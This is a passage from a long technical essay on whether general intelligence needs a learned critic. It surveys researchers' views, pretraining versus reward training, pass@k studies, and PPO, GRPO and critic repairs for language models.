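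LeCun wants the agent to have a critic, but he does not want it to learn mainly by trial and error. The agent trains a fast policy to copy the actions that its planner chose, much as AlphaGo Zero's actor copied its search. It could also learn part of its critic by watching an expert and inferring what objective would explain the expert's behaviour. In lecture slides, LeCun (2022) compared machine learning to a cake. The sponge is learning to predict any part of the input from the rest, which provides millions of bits of information per sample, and the cherry is pure reinforcement learning, which provides a few bits for some samples.

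### Sutskever on saving time

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is also enthusiastic about value functions. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before its solution gets a grade. With a value function, if the model concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, training could immediately discourage the decision to try it.

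Patel mentioned a concern from the Chinese company DeepSeek that a network may struggle to learn the values of half-finished solutions because there are so many possible ones. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning" and said he fully expected developers to use value functions.

However, he does not think value functions are necessary. He told Patel that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. He thinks the more fundamental problem is that today's models generalize much worse than people do.

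Being slower could still be a serious obstacle. In the pendulum experiments of Wei and colleagues, the critic-free method's disadvantage grew steeply with the length of the task. If something similar happened on year-long projects, the critic-free method would be too slow to be useful even though it could work in principle, which is compatible with Sutskever's remark.

Sutskever also recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions built in by evolution shape the human value function, and that people may need them to act effectively. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence, and brain damage rarely removes just one function. If the story is accurate, it suggests that a person can keep the intelligence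 that tests measure but lose much of the ability to run a life. Whether an AI with the same deficit would count as an AGI depends on the definition of AGI.

When Patel asked whether something like this sense of value could come implicitly from pretraining, Sutskever said it could, but that this was not completely obvious. He was more definite about learning after deployment, and imagines releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

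### What the companies have shown

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies with these views. The publication Transformer reported in mid-2026 that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion and had no plans to generate revenue. AMI Labs aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. The most relevant result comes from LeCun's time at Meta, where a robot using a model called V-JEPA 2 learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. This result is encouraging for his ideas about world models but provides little evidence about the critic.

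Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had no product at that point, and Transformer did not expect one for some time. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin say the company plans to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company. The main precedent is Silver's work at DeepMind on AlphaZero, which learned games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

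Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital. SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel, but he declined to explain his ideas about how to make machines learn as people do. None of this tests whether general intelligence needs a critic. A useful test would compare an agent that learned unfamiliar work over months with a version trained the same way but without a critic.

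### From judging outcomes to having a critic

Sutton, LeCun and Sutskever all start from the premise that an agent cannot learn to act well unless it has some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. This is hard to deny, but telling them apart does not always require a forecast. A courier, for example, can do it by looking at her pay at the end of the week. She needs a forecast only if waiting for the pay would do too much harm, and the forecast might not need its own component or training.

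A policy can contain evaluations without having a critic. Suppose an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value. Then the difference in value between two actions is

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Anyone who knew the courier's rule could work out her preferences from her behaviour. If she turns left 75% of the time and right 25% of the time, left must be worth $\log 3$, or about 1.1, more than right.

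Those probabilities don't indicate how good it is to be at the junction, which a critic estimates. Adding 10 to the value of both turns would not change the probabilities, so a courier with two excellent options and one with two terrible options could behave identically. Calculating a TD error requires that missing information, because the error compares the value of one situation with the value of the next. The network might still compute it internally while choosing an action, but the need to choose well does not guarantee that it will.

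A language model can also evaluate its work in words, as when it abandons a bad approach to a maths problem before reaching an answer. Developers use one language model to grade the output of another, and Patel suggested to Sutskever that this could count as a value function. If so, a system could have a useful critic that learned to judge mostly from human text.

The best reply is that something has to correct these judgements. A software courier that moves to a new city may bring a mistaken idea of what makes a good route. If it trains an estimate directly against the pay that follows, it can learn from the error in each wrong forecast. Reward training could also improve an implicit estimate, but only to the extent that a better estimate led to better-paid turns. This is a good argument for giving the estimate its own training target. The estimate doesn't need a separate network, since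 AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both its policy and its value estimate.

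## The case that pretraining is enough

A base model learns only to predict text, and nobody rewards it for good outcomes. But the people who wrote the text had goals and reasoned about how to reach them, so a model that predicts their writing well may learn to do some of both.

### How prediction could produce competence

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to lower the average log loss:

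$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gives the true token a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gives it a probability of 1/1,024.

Learning to multiply lowers a language model's pretraining loss, even though nobody rewards the model for correct answers. For example, the training text might include the line "Each of the 24 crates holds 17 bottles, so the lorry is carrying 408", with 408 as a single token. A model that predicts only that a three-digit number comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over the 900 candidates, has a loss of about 9.8 bits on that token. The loss falls to 0.15 bits if the model can multiply and gives 408 a probability of 0.9.

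Representing a writer's goals can similarly help a model predict text. For example, when someone on a car repair forum writes that her engine won't start and a mechanic asks whether the headlights come on, a model can predict that question better if it represents what the mechanic is trying to find out. A person can use this ability by writing the opening of a document in which an expert begins a task and letting the model continue it. The model's predictions of what the expert does next then serve as its policy.

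Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, doubt that prediction leads to real reasoning. A model that reads many lines like "5+3=8" might learn only that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number. That shortcut doesn't predict the 8, so learning to add would still lower the loss. But sums are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could have an excellent average loss and still add badly. Much of the text also gives an answer without the working.

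Loss is an imperfect guide to ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

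### Scale alone, or scale and some reward

The strong view is that a large enough predictor would be generally intelligent without any reward training. Sutskever defended something close to this in a 2023 interview with Patel, when he was still at OpenAI. He argued that a predictor could do more than copy people. Someone could ask it what an exceptionally wise and capable person would do, and it might extrapolate correctly even if no such person had ever existed.

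People who are optimistic about scaling do not necessarily think pretraining is enough. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from language models, because they still improve with scale. But his list of landmark discoveries includes training on human feedback and letting models reason at length before they answer, so he is defending language models as they exist, with their post-training.

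On the moderate view, pretraining supplies the abilities and a fairly small amount of reward training brings them out. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues take this view in their 2025 paper, "Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when". Patel gives pretraining slightly less credit. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he argues that nobody could have used reward to train a model from scratch to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad or write a whole application. The model needed a reasonable idea of what people do before it could succeed often enough to learn from success.

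He borrows an analogy from Sutskever, who compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but a civilization needs them to get from water wheels to solar panels. He also points out that starting from human games did not stop AlphaGo from becoming superhuman, even though AlphaZero later did better without them.

Patel also disputes Sutton's sharp distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses a token and gets a reward for predicting well. We can check this with the policy gradient. Suppose the model samples a token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the true token $x$, and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE and pretraining then change the weights, on average, in these directions:

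$$\text{REINFORCE: } \pi(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(x) \qquad\quad \text{pretraining: } \nabla_\theta \log \pi(x)$$

The two updates point in the same direction, but REINFORCE multiplies its update by the probability of a correct guess. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the reward learner gets no signal from 999 of every 1,000 guesses, while the pretrained model learns from the right answer every time. So Patel is right that the two methods are related, but REINFORCE is far less efficient when the right answer is unlikely. This also explains why he considers them complementary, since imitation can make good actions common enough for reward to work on them.

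### How much each token can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the size of this difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model chooses among perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and naming one takes about 16 bits, which is the most the model can learn from one token of text. Once it knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

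He checked this against his rough figures for GPT-4. It has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which could store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and its training text had about $10^{13}$ tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token, the same as his estimate.

In reward training, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a pass or fail. That result carries at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it carries 0.08.

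DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each mathematics competition problem, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord therefore assumed attempts of at least 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed a million tokens per attempt.

| Training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
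| Reward after 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| Reward after 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 bits |

Ord sums up the loss of efficiency as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

These are upper limits, as he stresses, and a model may learn much less from either source. Giving partial credit could raise the limit for reward. The bits also differ in usefulness. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt worked, while much of the information in text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

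Ord's best guess is that reward training has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills deeply, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. DeepMind had hoped its Atari agents would transfer what they learned between games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects models that rely more on reward to improve mainly at the tasks their developers chose.

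This is a strong argument for learning by prediction, but not for learning from human text in particular. Sutton's world model would also get information at every step, from what the agent senses. A critic cannot increase the information in a final pass-or-fail result, but it can reuse information from earlier attempts.

### What a base model can do in many attempts

If reward training only brings out existing abilities, a base model should already be able to solve the same problems occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt has

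$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 92% in 256.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them on 20% of attempts and the other on 1%. Reward training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%, while the trained model's cannot exceed 50%.

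*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models before and after reward training, using mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the models they were trained from (base models, in the mathematics tests) overtook them when given tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

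A model can get correct answers by luck if it has enough attempts. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find 23% of them in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' working on the hardest problems they had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from an easier school-level set, and for five of the six clear cases from AIME. Luck explains some of the successes, but apparently not most.

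They also compared six training methods. Only PPO has a learned critic, and having one made little difference. For every method, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

Another model did expand the range of problems it could solve, by learning to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This suggests that richer text can add abilities that reward training did not. However, R1 was itself trained with rewards, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have produced such text without reward training.

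Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in two newer models from the Qwen family, on 120 AIME problems:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward-trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
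| Qwen3-8B, reward-trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

Factual recall shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward training made correct answers to trivia questions much easier to elicit, but that the trained models' lead over the base models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The base models already contained many of the facts but rarely produced them.

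These results support the moderate view more than the strong one, because a person who needs one answer cannot use 256 candidates without a way to pick the right one. For a hard problem, picking the right answer may take as much skill as solving the problem.

### Getting more from a base model without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to pick better answers using only the base model's own probabilities. They raised the probability of each whole answer $\mathbf{x}$ to a power, giving $p(\mathbf{x})^\alpha$, and sampled in proportion to the result. This makes likely answers even more likely, an effect researchers call sharpening.

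Doing this to whole answers gives different results from doing it token by token. Suppose a courier's first turn is left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. Left leads to a single route, while right splits evenly into three. Squaring the probabilities of the first turns favours right, by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole routes favours left, because its one route gets 0.16 while the three routes on the right get $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ in total. Karan and Du argue that working with whole answers therefore favours steps with a few very likely continuations over steps with many unlikely ones.

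Nobody can list every possible answer, so their program starts with a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing probabilities. It repeats this many times. With a Qwen model specialized for mathematics, they got these scores:

| Test | Base model | Power sampling | Reward-trained (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
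| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 27.8% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

GRPO, a method of reward training without a critic, was applied here only to mathematics, so the programming result is not a comparison with the best that reward training could achieve. Power sampling also used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Even so, the base model had much more skill than one ordinary sample showed.

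Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tried it on AIME with the two Qwen models in their table and found no consistent benefit over taking the most likely token each time. On the 2024 problems, the smaller model scored 9.6% with power sampling, compared with 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 23.1% after reward training. This makes sense if the most likely answer to a hard problem is usually wrong, since sharpening would then make that wrong answer more common.

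Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reward training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%.

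The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else had made a few decisions, but those decisions mattered, and simple rules did not reproduce them. Each borrowed token also changed what the base model wrote next, so the 4% of tokens that were borrowed may account for much more than 4% of the skill.

### When reward training adds something new

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might produce new abilities. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of tasks, and reports gains whether the model gets few attempts or many.

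Interactive tasks have given the clearest exceptions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models acted, saw the result and acted again. The reward-trained versions stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, whether they were trained with GRPO, with PPO and its critic, or with a method that assigns credit to individual steps without a critic. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to find information did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16. That is a large gain in reliability, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't do the task, since the base models in the AIME table needed 256 to catch up.

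On long tasks, a gain in reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It succeeds on 1.2% of attempts, which gives it a 95% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256). If reward training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task 67% of the time, but measured by pass@256 it has gained almost no new ability.

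If the task is extended to 100 steps, the trained model still succeeds 13% of the time, while the base model succeeds about once in five billion attempts. No practical number of attempts would reveal that the base model "could" do it. Yet the improvement per step is the same as in the shorter task. So whether reward training creates abilities or only draws out existing ones depends partly on the length of the test, and results from short mathematics problems may understate how much reward training contributes to a year of work.

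Reward training also has limits, because it needs some successes to begin with. If each of the 20 steps offered ten options and a model chose at random, it would succeed once in $10^{20}$ attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that when the base model is hardly better than random, training on final outcomes may, in the worst case, need exponentially many attempts.

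Experiments show the same dependence on early successes. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on physics problems in which a familiar formula no longer applies. With reward training, an 8-billion-parameter model learned all 10 of the physical mechanisms it had already got right more than 10% of the time, but only six of the 32 it had got right less than 0.5% of the time. Neither more training nor a different reward removed the limit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action after that action has won in a predictable number of groups of attempts.

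Feedback before the end of a task can help a model learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete success earned a reward, but rewards for intermediate progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The researchers supplied those rewards themselves. A critic is meant to learn to provide similar feedback from experience, but it also needs some successes to learn from.

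### Beginning with reward

Patel uses AlphaGo as an example of how human data can help. Han and colleagues argue instead that AlphaZero did better because it never learned from human data. They suspect that pretraining leaves language models in a local optimum, where their reasoning is tied to familiar material, and that later reinforcement learning cannot easily get them out.

To separate reasoning from knowledge, Han and colleagues asked six models to write simple programs in two deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change what is there. In Befunge, the computer reads the program along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompts explained all the rules and included examples. These were some of the results, with ten examples in the prompt for the printing tasks:

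| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

A person who could sort a list in Python could probably do it in Brainfuck with the manual and enough patience, so the failures are good evidence that these models' skills were narrower than they seemed. OpenAI's o1 had extensive reward training, which may explain its lead in Brainfuck, but it had no such lead in Befunge, and the models also differ in many other ways.

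The scores are now old, and *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested later systems on four strange languages, including Brainfuck and a version of Befunge. As its title indicates, leading agents now adapt by metaprogramming, or writing programs that write or manipulate other programs. That weakens any claim that language models cannot transfer their skills, but it does not help the case for pretraining alone, since developers also train such agents by reward.

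Han and colleagues also trained agents to play Go on a small 9×9 board. An agent that learned only from reward won every game against one that had only copied expert players. It won 66% of games against an agent that had copied experts and then trained by reward, with a penalty for straying from what it had copied. When that penalty was stronger, the reward-only agent won 92%. The penalty seems to have caused much of the difference, and Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same policy. They included it because developers often use such a penalty to keep language models from producing gibberish that earns reward. But not everyone uses one, and Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared training methods.

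A final experiment used a small language model and multiple-choice questions about perpendicular vectors. The original model scored 89% on new questions, and reward training raised this to 93%. When the model first learned to copy bare answers and then trained by reward, it scored 80%, because it had stopped working through the problems. This result is a warning about training on answers without reasoning, but it is not evidence that pretraining itself does harm, because the best model in the experiment had been through ordinary pretraining.

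They propose using rewards to train a model to reason from the beginning. Random exploration in ordinary language would be hopeless because the model would have about 40,000 tokens to choose from at every step. They would instead start with artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens, gradually make the tasks harder, and later transfer the reasoning to language. The model would work with a short input and look up facts in a separate memory.

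They acknowledge that this might cost too much and that skills from artificial tasks might not transfer. The proposal requires reward but not a critic, although AlphaZero, their main precedent, had one.

### Where the computing power goes

The leading companies no longer rely mainly on larger pretraining runs. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel writes that they now train models on millions of checkable tasks and hope that general problem-solving will follow.

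Developers rarely publish how they divide computing power between the two kinds of training, so the evidence is indirect. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several developers, involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This measures one supplier's workload, and a supplier of training tasks would see little of the computing used for pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) said in November that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

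OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provided more direct evidence that month by publishing the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Ord suspects that the flat stretch may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

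If the chart is roughly right, it is the best evidence against the strong view, because OpenAI's models became much more useful for almost three years while their ability to predict text hardly changed. The chart fits the moderate view better, although post-training that accounts for three years of progress is more than a finishing touch. But Mowshowitz sees the loss falling again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large improvement by GPT-6.2, so OpenAI evidently still finds it worthwhile to build better predictors before training them by reward.

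## Training language models by reward, with and without a critic

A language model can be trained by reward with or without a critic. OpenAI used a critic in 2022, when it trained its InstructGPT model with PPO to follow instructions. By 2025 most open projects had dropped the critic, and several research groups have since tried to bring it back. Some of them have trained the same model on the same tasks with and without a critic, and these comparisons are the most direct evidence available on what a critic adds to a language model.

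### Tokens as actions

To train a language model by reward, researchers treat writing as a series of actions. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens, according to Yang and colleagues. Each action has only one possible result, which is the old text with one more token on the end. The reward is usually 0 until the last token, when a program checks the answer or a learned reward model scores it. Developers normally set the discount $\gamma$ to 1.

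The critic in PPO is typically a second language model as large as the policy. Instead of probabilities for the next token, it produces a single number after each token, its prediction of the final reward. PPO uses these predictions to calculate an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for every token, by generalized advantage estimation, and then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

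Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing. These limits stop one batch of attempts from changing the policy too much.

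Suppose the prompt asks for 23 × 17, and the model answers correctly on a quarter of its attempts. On one attempt it correctly writes that 23 × 10 is 230, then wrongly writes that 23 × 7 is 151, and answers 381 instead of 391. A good critic might estimate the chance of a correct answer as 0.25 at the start, 0.30 after the correct product and 0.02 after the mistake. If we treat each product as one action and set $\lambda$ to 0, the correct step gets a credit of +0.05 and the mistake gets −0.28.

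### Four attempts at one problem

GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, can use the same clipped objective but has no critic. The model makes a group of attempts at one prompt, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation.

If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the failed multiplication is in this group, the correct step and the mistake both get −0.58. As with REINFORCE, errors of this kind average out only over many attempts.

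GRPO estimates the prompt's value by counting successes in the group and taking the mean. It doesn't estimate the value of any later point in the response. It discards the estimate after the update and doesn't learn a value function.

GRPO includes each attempt's own reward in the mean, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. Wei and colleagues show that this does little harm if GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With four attempts, the average update is then three quarters the size of the true gradient and points in the same direction. The division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. For example, a lone success among 16 attempts gets +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

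If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why most projects dropped the critic

Wei and colleagues date the change to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned to reason from GRPO training, with rewards for answers that a program could check. They report that open projects then largely abandoned critics to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value estimates.

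Training without a critic can save a lot of memory and time. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) lists four models that PPO typically keeps in memory when it trains on human preferences: the actor, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original model that keeps the actor from drifting too far. A project that checks answers with a program instead of a reward model, and drops the critic and the frozen copy, needs only the actor. According to Yang and colleagues, ReMax, an earlier critic-free method, matched PPO's results while using half as much memory and training twice as fast.

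Unlike most agents, language models can also retry a task from the same starting point. A courier can't repeat the same Tuesday, with the same parcels and traffic, to find out how well such a day usually goes, so she has to rely on an estimate from past shifts. A language model can start again from the same prompt as many times as its developers' compute budget allows, so the rewards from a few extra attempts can replace the estimate that a critic would have learned.

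GRPO works best when the model is already fairly capable. If the model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 97% chance of containing both a success and a failure. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all groups provide no training signal. Pretraining makes GRPO practical by providing early successes, though training with a critic also depends on them.

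*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, MiniMax-M1 and two Kimi models as trained without a value network, and includes ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking among the projects that tried to repair the critic instead. All six models date from 2025 and come from Chinese companies, so we can infer little from them about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained their 2026 models. A model's success is not evidence for either side unless its developer discloses whether it trained a critic.

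### How PPO failed on long answers

Doubts about critics had a practical basis. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. "CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in how the critic learned.

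One problem was the critic's starting point. Developers often begin with a copy of the reward model, since both networks read text and produce a number. But a reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to give lower scores to text that is further from completion. When it serves as a critic, its predictions rise as more of the answer is written, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Each step then looks like a small improvement, and because these false improvements add up, the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this pushed the language model towards short answers.

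The other fault was the usual choice of $\lambda = 0.95$. A final reward then reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and a token 1,000 places earlier with a weight of about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. So the critic was learning about the early part of a long answer almost entirely from its own value estimates at later tokens. This value of $\lambda$ came from games and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout an attempt and the total varies a lot.

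To fix this, they trained the critic before the policy started to change, using answers from the fixed starting policy. They also set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, so that it learned only from actual outcomes, and kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the actor. The score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and both changes were necessary for the best result.

In this design the critic no longer learns by bootstrapping, so it can learn only after each attempt finishes, although the actor still relies on the critic's later estimates.

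ByteDance's researchers extended the method in *VAPO* (2025). A fixed $\lambda$ suits only one length of answer, so they made it depend on the length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.9998 for a 10,000-token answer. In both cases, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.14.

VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAPO, a critic-free method, scored more than 10 points lower with the same starting model. None of VAPO's runs crashed. However, VAPO also uses several techniques from critic-free training. It samples groups of attempts, as GRPO does, and uses DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens to become common. It also trains the model directly to imitate its own successful attempts. So VAPO is good evidence that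 a system with a critic can beat a strong system without one, but it doesn't establish how much of the lead came from the critic.

Li and colleagues think the critic has been blamed too much for PPO's instability. Their PPO runs became unstable when they made between 2 and 16 updates from each batch of attempts, but stayed stable for hundreds of steps when they made only one. This is one group's experience with one small model, but it suggests that some projects may have dropped critics because of instability caused by their update settings.

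### One attempt per prompt

Retrying takes little computation when an attempt is one page of mathematics, but much more when the model has to repair software by reading files, editing them and running tests. *Li²SAO* (2026), which adds an actor-critic step to this kind of training, allows each attempt up to 300 turns and an hour. In a software-repair experiment in *PEARL* (2026), generating attempts took 81.8% of the training time, even with four times as many processors assigned to it as to updating the model.

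Groups are awkward here because GRPO can't calculate a mean until every attempt in the group has finished. Many systems avoid idle processors by training asynchronously, updating the policy while other attempts are still running. Some of the attempts then come from an outdated policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making one attempt per prompt to reduce this mismatch. It also points out that an agent learning from real use often gets only one attempt. For example, a customer usually asks for a refund once, so the agent has no group of replies to compare.

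SAO uses only one attempt, so there is no group to average. Wei and colleagues list it among the critic-based methods with strong reported results relative to GRPO. Its designers report that training stayed stable with outdated attempts and that the model could adapt to a changing environment in simulated online learning.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several repairs into one method. The critic's predictions must stay within the range of possible rewards, such as 0 to 1. The critic learns from actual outcomes, and $\lambda$ depends on the answer's length, as in VAPO. The critic may also receive information that the policy cannot, such as a reference solution. This is legitimate because the critic is needed only during training and the reference solution doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next.

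In tests on models with 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat group-based training while using only one response per prompt. The tests covered only mathematics and answers graded against written criteria. They compared methods by the number of attempts, which leaves out the computing and memory the critic needed.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

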